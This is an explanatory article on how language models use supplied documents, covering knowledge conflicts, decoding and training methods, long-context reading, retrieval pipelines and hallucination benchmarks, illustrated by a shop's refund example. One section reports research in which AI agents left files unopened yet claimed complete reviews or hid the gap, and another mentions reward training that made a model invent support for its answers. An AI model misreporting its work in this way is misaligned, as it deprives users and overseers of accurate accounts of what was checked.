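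The labels depend on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off the four most influential heads in the small model Gemma-2b, one at a time. Removing one of these heads raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.13 when the context was a one-sentence falsehood, but lowered it by 0.17 when the context was a coherent false passage. Two of the four heads reversed in this way. Combining interventions was also unreliable. Switching off the best three heads raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. A head acts on what earlier layers pass to it, so changing one head can change what another does.

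Other researchers look for a direction in the model's activations instead of individual parts. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, ran a model on questions with and without a contradicting passage, averaged its internal activations in each case and took the difference, $v$. Adding a multiple of $v$ at one layer pushed the model towards memory, and subtracting it pushed it towards the passage. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from 36.7% to 56.0% with Qwen3-8B, but only from 49.4% to 55.5% with Llama-3.1-8B. The same direction also improved the use of retrieved documents and explicit rules, which suggests that its effect extends beyond questions about capital cities.

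However, steering a model along a direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it isn't steered. Shih and colleagues tested this by taking the model's activation along an "authority" direction in the "definitely purple" run and inserting it into the "rumour" run, then doing the reverse. The two insertions together closed 68% of the difference between the prompts in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random directions had almost no effect. Those figures add the effects of both insertions, so a single one moved the answers on average about 34%, 28% and 15% of the way. The direction is evidently only part of the mechanism.

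A direction learned from questions about colours also transferred poorly, closing 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, against 57% for one learned on those questions. In another test, a direction distinguished authoritative from doubtful prompts almost perfectly, yet intervening along it at any single layer changed the answers by less than four points. The evidence is reasonably firm that small open models contain signals that affect the choice between memory and context, but it does not show that a fixed set of components settles that choice in every model and task.

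### Amplifying what the context changes

Someone who controls the software that runs the model can intervene in the choice of each token. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced, scores each next token twice, once with the document and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$p(y_t) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

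Here $c$ is the document, $x$ the question and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. A logit is a token's raw score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. With $\alpha = 1$, each token's weight is the square of its probability with the document, divided by its probability without the document.

Suppose the shop's model is about to write the refund amount, and that each amount is a single token. Both runs include the order record, but only one includes the policy. The probabilities in this example are invented.

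| Amount | Without the policy | With the policy | Weight at $\alpha = 1$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 3% |
| $216 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 74% |
| $24 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 23% |

Ordinary decoding would most likely produce $240. The contrast nearly eliminates that answer, because the model would have written it without the policy and the policy made it less likely. But the $24 fee in the last row is a misreading of the policy, and its probability has risen from 5% to 23%. The method raises the probability of any answer the document makes more likely, including misreadings of the document.

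On questions with swapped answers, context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. Where nothing conflicted, it lowered FLAN-T5 11B's score from 85.5% to 82.5% on questions that had been part of that model's training. Later versions try to avoid that loss. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes one, AdaCAD, that resets $\alpha$ at every token according to how far the two sets of probabilities differ. *Accept or Repair* (2026) keeps the model's first answer if the passage supports it and applies the contrast only if it doesn't. No version is clearly best. Augenstein's group compared a wide range of techniques, from prompting to intervening inside the model, and found that the best choice varied from model to model. Every contrast also needs the model's full scores with and without the document, so the method mainly suits companies that run a model themselves.

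### Training on supported answers

The simplest way to train a model out of this habit is to include conflicts in the training data. Longpre and colleagues added passages in which the original answer had been replaced with another, and trained the model to give the replacement. The memorization ratio on familiar questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unaltered news questions, which the model had not trained on, rose from 21.4% to 25.8%.

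Most current work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice of score is critical, because a score that measures only whether the final answer is right leaves the rest of the reply unconstrained. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that such training nearly doubled the rate at which a medical model invented support for its answers, from 16.5% to 31.8%. Making the score depend on faithfulness to the evidence cut the rate to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy. *GRACE* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem in a very small model, whose faithfulness score dropped from 67.7 to 63.6 as its answers improved.

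A method from October 2026, in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues), works as follows:

1. The researchers take pairs of true and false answers to the same question and find the attention heads whose output differs consistently in size between the two. A small network, the critic, learns to turn those sizes into a risk score $H$ between 0 and 1. They then freeze it.
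2. They give one language model three sets of add-on weights, for three jobs: restating the question, choosing passages and writing the answer. Worked examples teach each its basic format.
3. The system answers a training question. A program measures the answer's word overlap with a reference answer, a score called $F_1$, and the critic supplies $H$.
4. The reward is $R = wF_1 - \lambda H$, where $w$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between correctness and risk.
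5. If $R$ beats the recent average, training makes all three outputs more likely, and if it falls short, less likely. Only the add-on weights change.

If asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, a system trained on $F_1$ alone might give the right year and then add the number of rivets, which the passage doesn't mention. The risk term is meant to discourage such additions. The share of answers containing unsupported claims was lower than the strongest rival system's by 10.74 points with Qwen3-8B, 5.62 with Llama3-8B and 3.34 with Llama2-13B. The answers were also slightly more accurate on average.

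The critic in this design learned from true and false statements rather than supported and unsupported ones, so it could in principle rate a correct fact from memory as low-risk. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) targets grounding more directly. It asks a model whether the context supports the answer "regardless of whether it seems right or wrong" and uses the probability of "yes" as a reward.

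Models need a separate incentive to abstain. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trains a model on each question twice, once with a context that contains the answer and once with a context that doesn't, and penalises both guessing and needless refusal. But when the context is sufficient, its main reward scores a wrong answer higher than an abstention. A shop would want the opposite, since a model that can't work out the fee should pass the question to staff rather than promise $240.

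### When following the document is the mistake

All of these remedies can push a model towards the supplied text, which may be wrong. The fluent passages that Xie and colleagues used were largely false, and they misled the same model that had written them. Jeripity Venkata points out that the near-perfect scores for lone documents also mean that a false document can deceive a model as easily as a true one can correct it.

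The shop can lose $24 this way even when the model's memory plays no part. The customer might write, "Your policy gives a full refund within 30 days, so you owe me $240," and her message is part of the context too. In a similar test, Perez gave models a data sheet that listed no supermarket within walking distance of a point in Chicago, then had the user praise the area's easy access to supermarkets. Whether a model corrected the user depended more on its family and generation than on its size. Someone might also delete the fee clause from the policy file. The model would then promise $240, and its answer would be fully grounded in the file.

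Training a model only to follow the context, or only to resist misleading context, can produce lower scores than training it to handle both. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, compared methods on questions where the context contradicts the model's memory and on questions where the documents contradict one another. With Qwen2.5-7B, a method that trains the model to follow the context scored 73.3 on the first kind and 77.8 on the second, while one that trains it to resist misleading context scored 78.2 and 74.8. Their own method, which trains on both kinds and gives extra practice on whichever is lagging, scored 83.0 and 82.0.

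*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reflects a growing view that neither the model's memory nor the supplied text should always prevail. It surveys several alternatives, including having the model trust the text less when it is more confident in its own answer, and having it output the remembered answer and the document's answer side by side.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to a company's own terms. It may have high confidence that shops give full refunds, but that should not override the 10% fee this shop charges. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, which could lead the shop's model to reject the correct answer of $216. But the same advice makes sense for a medical guideline with a misplaced decimal point or a policy that sets a deadline of 31 June, because the model's memory may be the system's only way to catch the error. For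 the refund, it makes sense to give authority to the approved policy specifically, not to any text in the context. The model should answer $216 and, if something in the policy looks wrong, alert a member of staff instead of changing the amount.

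## Pasting in whole documents

Giving the approved policy authority over other text helps only if the policy is in the context. The surest way to put it there is to paste in the whole document. The shop's policy and order record fill about a page, so pasting them in is enough. Choosing a method is harder for a company with three equipment manuals or several hundred contracts.

Current models accept very long prompts. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) give GPT-5.5's context window, the most text it can read at once, as 1.05 million tokens (very roughly 800,000 English words). Long prompts can cost extra. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Google and OpenAI charged more above 200,000 and 272,000 tokens respectively, while Anthropic had dropped its surcharge.

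### When pasting everything pays

Hamilton and colleagues compared pasting with searching on 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, received either the full text of all three manuals, about 248,000 tokens, or a few passages found by a search, about 8,400 tokens. With the full manuals, they answered 73.1% of the questions correctly, against 65.4% with the better of two search methods. In 52 cases only the full manuals led to a correct answer, and in 27 only the search did.

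Response times were similar, but the full manuals cost 11.8 cents per question and the search 0.45 cents, a 26-fold difference. Each additional correct answer therefore cost

$$\frac{\$0.1181 - \$0.0045}{0.731 - 0.654} \approx \$1.48.$$

A company that spends $4 of staff time on every question its model gets wrong would save money overall by pasting in whole documents. The accuracy figures are probably a little low for both methods, because the judging model sometimes counted it as an error when a model rightly declined to answer a question whose expert answer relied on facts outside the manuals.

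Whole documents also preserve information that passages lose. A sentence that allows returns within 14 days doesn't show, on its own, which version of the policy it came from. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of loss with questions that identified a research paper only by its first author or a few words of its title. Five leading models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they read all 11 candidate papers than when they read the best selection of passages. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In another of the paper's experiments, on news articles, the gap was much larger, at 26 to 34 percentage points, but the comparison was uneven because the prompts with whole articles always included the right ones, while the search had to find them among 609.

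### What happened to "lost in the middle"

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models used a document less well when it was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was near either end. For GPT-3.5, the difference could exceed 20 points. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper, attributes the pattern to the tasks models are trained on. Tasks that require recall from the whole text favour its beginning, tasks that depend mostly on recent text favour its end, and training on both produces the dip in the middle.

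The dip has since become much shallower. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions. On English questions, the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Some gaps were wider in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Letting the DeepSeek models reason at length before answering made their results more even.

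The other 19 documents were picked at random, however, whereas a company's files tend to resemble one another. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a maths problem in the middle or at the end of other text. When the other text was ordinary prose, three of the five models tested with it did about equally well in both cases. When it consisted of other unanswered maths problems, four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scored 16 to 56 points lower with the problem in the middle. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems.

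Each of those scores rests on only 50 problems, and a page of unanswered problems may leave it unclear which one the model should solve. At the shortest length, about 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought all nine models back to within four points of their usual accuracy. The finding still matters for the shop because the old returns policy closely resembles the new one. Removing the old policy probably helps more than removing the same amount of unrelated text. Position can also matter more under a strict prompt, as in the Balzac experiment.

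Length itself also seems to do harm. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes tests of five models on maths, coding and question answering. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could find every relevant fact. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence came right before the question. Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that 18 models became less reliable with length even on simple tasks. Chroma benefits from that conclusion because it sells a database for searching documents, but the other paper's results also support it.

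Having the model copy out the evidence first, as in the returns-desk prompt, also helps here because it turns a long task into a short one. Banerjee and colleagues tested a related method, asking for the line numbers behind each answer. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, this raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points but did not help GPT-OSS-120B.

### Fabrication in 172 billion tokens of tests

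These experiments mostly measure whether a model finds an answer that is in the text. Roig also measured how often models make up an answer when the text doesn't contain one, in 4,264 test runs that used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input.

Roig filled a database with made-up entities and facts, then used templates rather than a language model to turn the records into documents. Because the database contains every entity and fact in the documents, a program can score the answers without a human or a judging model. A shop could do the same by generating 500 orders and then asking about order 501, which doesn't exist.

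Some questions required finding a fact in a single document, and others required counting, adding or comparing across several. The rest were the unanswerable questions described earlier, which test for fabrication. Roig ran 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 32,000 tokens of documents. Of these, 26 could also handle 128,000 tokens and 11 could handle 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the choice of the next token is.

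The table shows some of the results, using the best temperature for each figure. "Facts found" is the share of single-document questions that the model answered correctly, and the other columns show how often it fabricated an answer to a probe.

| Model | Facts found, 32K | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 128K | Fabrication, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.19% | 3.19% | not run |
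| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.37% | 12.43% | not run |
| MiniMax M2 | 97.3% | 6.55% | 7.22% | not run |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 94.6% | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.50% | 56.67% | not run |

GLM 4.5 fabricated the fewest answers at 32,000 tokens. Other strong models typically fabricated answers to about 5–7% of the probes at that length, and the median model to about 25%. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the rate rose in 19 of the 26 models, but the median change was under four percentage points. Some models did much worse at 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.6 was among the better models at the shorter lengths but fabricated answers to more than two thirds of the probes at 200,000.

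Only 11 models ran at 200,000 tokens, the longest test, and all of them exceeded 10%. Of the five models that had stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens, only Qwen3 Next ran at 200,000, where it exceeded 10% by a quarter of a percentage point. The result is good evidence that a model can fail well within its advertised context window, but weaker evidence that no open-weight model could have stayed under 10%.

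GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found almost the same share of the facts, but GLM fabricated answers to 3% of the probes and Llama to 50%. A model that finds most of the facts may therefore still fabricate often. The seven models that found fewer than 70% of the facts all had fabrication rates of about 40% or more, so a low share is a warning sign. Roig attributes resistance to fabrication mainly to training, since it varied more by model family than by size. Llama 3.1's largest version, with 405 billion parameters, still fabricated 26.5% of the time.

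The results on temperature are less clear than Roig suggests. At temperature zero, a common choice for factual work, the software always takes the most likely token. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of cases and the least fabrication in 47%. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but zero did better than chance. It was tested against three higher settings, so if temperature made no difference, it would have the least fabrication in only about 25% of cases.

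Setting the temperature to 0 makes endless repetition more likely on long inputs, which is the stronger argument against it. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the output limit in 14% of its answers at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. The choice of temperature rarely changed overall accuracy by more than three points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

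Template documents are tidier than real ones. A company's files contain outdated versions, contradictions and several names for the same product, so fabrication rates on them could differ a good deal from these. The tests were only in English and included no proprietary models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells systems for this kind of work. However, the automatic scoring leaves little room for favouritism, and Roig has promised to release the raw outputs.

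### Files that an agent never opens

Pasting a document puts every word of it in the model's context. An agent typically receives a folder instead, and a file's text enters the context only when the agent opens the file or a search displays some of its lines. A company can therefore supply a document that the model never reads, even when the whole folder would fit in the context window.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a set of tests called OverclaimBench to measure how often this happens. They gave agents five review jobs: three on software or infrastructure code, one on a collection of mathematical proofs and one on a team's backlog of tasks. The folders held between 100 and 519 files to review. The largest took up 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so those models had room for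 every file. The prompts asked each agent to report how it did its review.

A program then searched the log of each run for text from every file. It counted a file as opened if the agent had received even one line that appeared nowhere else in the folder. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

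In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the reader. It explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the gap in 27.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs in one run and reported reading all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 code files but said it had read them all and that this was "not a sample". Its review missed a defect in one of the 46 unopened files. Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them.

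In another run, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group it had not read. But models disclosed the gap in only 19.6% of incomplete runs, and even the best model, Claude Opus 5, misled the reader in 59% of its own.

The researchers had planted defects in the files to measure how many an incomplete review would miss. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. These figures combine jobs of different difficulty, so unread files may not account for the whole difference. The most direct evidence is that agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

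Even among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the text. A model can also miss what is in its context. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. The runs that approved it had restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. The researchers suggest that the model was reconstructing a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

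Dividing the work among agents can improve coverage. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the main agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but because there were fewer incomplete reviews, the share of all reviews that were misleading in this way fell from 46% to about 31%.

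Smyth and colleagues designed the five jobs to be demanding and refined them mainly against Claude Opus, so the 67.9% rate won't necessarily hold for other tasks. A language model also judged whether each report was misleading. Its verdicts were consistent when repeated, but they could still be wrong. The count of unopened files comes straight from the logs, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

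### Preparing and checking a folder

Suppose the shop's returns folder contains both versions of the policy, the customer's order record and 40 old reply templates. The shop can prepare the folder and check how the model reads it as follows.

1. Cut what is irrelevant. The templates can go, since they contain promises made under old terms. The order arrived on 20 May, so software can also remove the old policy by its dates before the model sees anything. Hamilton and colleagues suggest something similar for manuals, where the system would identify the machine in question and load only the sections about it. If it isn't clear whether a document matters, the shop should keep it, because the model can't apply a rule it never receives.

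2. Label what remains. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends marking off each document separately, with its source and other details. It also advises putting long documents first and the question last, which Anthropic says improved answers by up to 30% in its tests. The shop's labels might read:

> Document 1 of 2: Returns policy, version 2. This version applies to orders delivered on or after 1 May and replaces version 1.
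   >
   > Document 2 of 2: Order record, copied from the order system on 8 June.

3. Ask for a list of what the model read. For each document, the list should give the number, the date and a copied sentence that bears on the question, or state that nothing in it does. An agent should also list every file that it did not open or opened only in part.

4. Compare the list with the log. For pasted documents, the log is the saved prompt, which shows whether both documents arrived complete. For an agent, it is the record of the text that its tools returned, including text returned to any agents that helped it. File names in the log are not enough, because listing a folder displays the names without the contents. A short program can find every file on the agent's list whose text never appears in the log. If the list names 240 files and the log contains text from one, the review should go back to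 the agent before anyone relies on its findings.

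## Retrieving passages by search

A company with several hundred contracts can't paste them all into every prompt, but it can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search selects the passages to include. Everything that can go wrong with a pasted document can still go wrong, and the search may also miss the sentence needed to answer the question.

Suppose the shop now has several thousand pages of policies, supplier terms and help articles. The customer writes, "If I return this order, how much will I get back?" The answer depends on two sentences in the current policy: "Customers may return an order within 30 days of delivery" and, in a later section on charges, "We deduct a 10% restocking fee from the order price." Software adds the customer's order record separately.

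### From the policy file to the prompt

The software first splits each document into passages, often called chunks. Short passages take little compute to read and each covers one subject, but they can separate a rule from its exceptions. If the shop splits its policy every 100 words, the 30-day rule and the fee will probably end up in different passages, and neither may include the heading that identifies the version. Longer passages keep these together, but a passage that covers five subjects matches a question about one of them less closely. Splitting at section headings and copying the document's title and date onto every passage is a sensible compromise. The usual sign of bad splitting is an answer that gives a rule correctly but omits its exception.

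Next, the software builds an index. A keyword index records which passages contain each word. A standard formula called BM25 then ranks passages by how many of the question's words they contain, giving rare words more weight. Keyword search is fast, easy to inspect and good at finding exact strings such as product codes, but it does badly when the question and the document use different words. The fee sentence shares only the word "order" with the customer's question, and half the shop's files contain that word. In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti tried to fix this by adding related words from a dictionary database to each question. They dropped the idea because the gains were marginal and the extra words sometimes made the results less precise.

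The alternative is to index by embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The software computes one for every passage in advance and one for each question as it arrives. It can then score a passage by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

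Here $q$ is the question's embedding and $d$ is the passage's, and a score near 1 means a close match. This kind of search can connect "how much will I get back" with "restocking fee". But two passages can mean nearly the same thing and differ in the one detail that matters, such as 14 days instead of 30. When the search fails, it typically returns passages on the right subject but about the wrong product, country or version.

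Many systems run both searches and merge the results. Because the two kinds of score are on different scales, the software either rescales them or ignores them and uses only each passage's position in the two lists. Mala and colleagues describe a common method of the latter sort, reciprocal rank fusion:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{\varepsilon + r_i(d)}$$

The rank $r_i(d)$ is the position of passage $d$ in list $i$, and the constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the top few places from dominating. The example below uses invented ranks and sets $\varepsilon$ to 60.

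| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30-day rule | 1 | 2 | 0.0325 |
| When refunds reach the customer's card | 3 | 1 | 0.0323 |
| How to pack a return | 2 | 4 | 0.0318 |
| The 10% restocking fee | 20 | 3 | 0.0284 |

If the software passes on only the top three passages, it leaves out the one with the fee, which the embedding search alone would have kept. Merging helps when each search finds passages the other misses, but a passage that ranks well in one list can be lost if it ranks very low in the other.

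A reranker, which is a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how well the passage answers the question, may fix this. An embedding has to summarise the passage before the question is asked. The reranker has to run once for each passage, so systems apply it only to the first few dozen results. It could move the passage with the fee from fourth place to second, but it can't recover a passage that the first search left out. Saving the results from before and after reranking shows which step lost the passage.

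The software then inserts the best passages into the prompt. Inserting more passages makes it more likely that the fee is included, but they cost more and add similar-looking text that can mislead the model. One way around this is to search over short passages and insert the whole section or document that each came from. For the shop's one-page policy, this would include the fee along with the 30-day rule. Anyone who can add a file to the collection, or publish a page that a web search finds, can also plant text there to mislead the model.

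Finally, the model writes its answer under instructions like those in the returns-desk prompt. The main choice here is how readily it should abstain.

### Three routes to the same wrong answer

The customer may receive a promise of $240 for quite different reasons.

| What the model received | What went wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the returns policy | The search missed the policy and the model answered from memory | Combined search, or a second search in different words |
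| The 30-day rule without the fee | The passages were relevant but not sufficient | Longer passages, or abstention |
| Both sentences | The answer departed from its source | A better prompt or model, or a check on the finished answer |

The answer is identical in all three cases, so only the saved prompt shows which one happened. Without it, a company could easily spend money on the wrong fix.

Suppose the search supplies everything needed for 90% of questions, and the model answers correctly from that material 95% of the time. The share of correct, grounded answers is then

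$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855,$$

or 85.5%. Of 1,000 questions, 100 fail at the search and 45 at the answer. A model that never departed from its passages would raise the total to 90% at most. Improving the search from 90% to 95% would do slightly better, at 90.25%.

The refund question is harder because it needs two passages. If the search independently finds each one 90% of the time, it finds both 81% of the time, and the share of correct answers falls to about 77%. Splitting the policy into larger passages might avoid that loss.

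The calculation leaves out what the model does with the 100 questions for which the search failed. It may abstain, which takes up some of the shop's staff time, or it may generate an answer promising $240.

### When the passages are not enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and two universities, introduced a way to tell these questions apart. It defines a question as having sufficient context if a plausible answer exists given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. Context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is not sufficient.

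One example is the question of which country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer it, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. The answer can depend on combining facts but not on guessing at a link between them, so knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to determine where Bob was born.

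Software can test whether passages are sufficient to answer a question before the model writes anything, because the test needs only the question and the passages, while the "According to the source" test of Rashkin and colleagues needs a finished claim. The sufficiency test does not check whether the passages are true, so a passage with a wrong answer can be sufficient.

Joren and colleagues automated the test by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. The model's labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases, with a margin of error of about five points either way. Checking whether the passages contained the known correct answer matched the human labels 81% of the time, but a working system can't use this method because it doesn't have the correct answer.

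For company rules, no test of the passages alone can detect an exception that they don't mention. The shop's 30-day sentence doesn't include amounts, so a careful judge should find it insufficient for the refund question. But if the sentence ended "for a refund", a judge would probably accept it as support for $240, because nothing in it indicates that there is a fee somewhere else. A cross-reference such as "less the charges in section 4" would help by showing the judge that something is missing and giving the software a place to look.

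The researchers then sorted questions from three public collections by whether the retrieved passages were sufficient. In one collection, whose questions require combining several facts, the passages were insufficient 55.4% of the time. Raising the text limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient context, but raising it further to 10,000 barely increased it.

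Adding passages improved accuracy overall, but it also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Retrieval is meant to cause part of that drop, since many of the passages contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models still tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. These models date from 2024, and current ones may well behave better.

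Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may raise a model's confidence. In the shop's case, the 30-day rule and the $240 price supply everything in the answer except the fee. This explanation would also fit the abstention circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but neither study tested that connection.

Models still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the passages were insufficient, sometimes by luck on a yes-or-no question and often from memory. Passages could also supply part of an answer and leave the rest to memory, as when the text listed the actresses in a film but the question also required knowing which role one of them had played on television.

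For that reason, the researchers advise against abstaining every time the context is insufficient. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether it was right, and had the system abstain when the combined score fell below a chosen threshold. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%, although the label didn't help the small Gemma model on the hardest collection. This approach makes sense for general knowledge, but for a shop's own terms it seems better never to answer from insufficient passages. The system would instead search again in different words and, if that failed, pass the question to staff.

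Better search would not have removed all the errors. Even with sufficient passages, the models usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions. Sometimes the reference answer conflicted with the source. In other cases the passages contained all the facts, but the model failed to combine them, particularly when the question needed several steps or arithmetic, as the $216 refund does.

### Legal research tools

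Sellers of legal research software promoted retrieval early on as a cure for made-up case law. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this and similar promises in *Hallucination-Free?*, using more than 200 preregistered legal questions and reviewing the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Refusals and answers without proper citations counted as incomplete.

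The three commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so, as in the Balzac experiment, a low hallucination rate is not enough to recommend a tool.

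Magesh and colleagues explain that search is especially hard in law because most search systems match texts by similarity. A rule from the wrong state can be worded almost exactly like the right one, and a general rule can resemble its own exception. A decision also keeps its original wording after a court overrules it. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied a legal standard from *Casey*, an abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The shop runs the same risk whenever a search finds its old returns policy.

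A later test had better results but measured something different. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 US legal research questions to three other legal tools, to ChatGPT with web search and to lawyers working without generative AI. The legal tools and ChatGPT each averaged 80% for accuracy. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products got 74–78% and the lawyers 69%. The legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources, which suggests that a specialist collection still helps. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, which is consistent with what Magesh and colleagues wrote about legal search.

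The difference between the earlier 65% and the 80% does not show that the problem is nearly solved. Vals AI did not count hallucinations, and vendors could withdraw their products before publication. Legal IT Insider pointed out in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the market leaders were missing. The grading was also more lenient about grounding. When ChatGPT reported that it could not find a particular judgment or law, it still answered from memory, and some of those answers earned partial credit.

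### HalluHard: checking what the cited source says

HalluHard, a benchmark Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, comes closer to a follow-up to the Magesh study because it takes most of its legal questions from that study. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model writes a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so the model under test answers three times, with the whole conversation in its context. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

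The check on those citations is unusually thorough:

1. A model extracts individual claims from the answer, each with its citation.
2. Software searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds, until a planning model judges that it has enough evidence.
3. It fetches the full text of the most promising pages, including PDFs, and uses embeddings to select the 1,500 or so words most relevant to the claim.
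4. A judging model decides separately whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages and functions that don't exist, and fails the whole answer if it finds one. To limit costs, the researchers scored only 100 conversations in each of the other three subjects, with five claims from each answer. They scored all 200 programming conversations.

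Claude Opus 4.5 with web search was the strongest configuration. Search cut its average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. The table shows the rates for the two models tested both without and with search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
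| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

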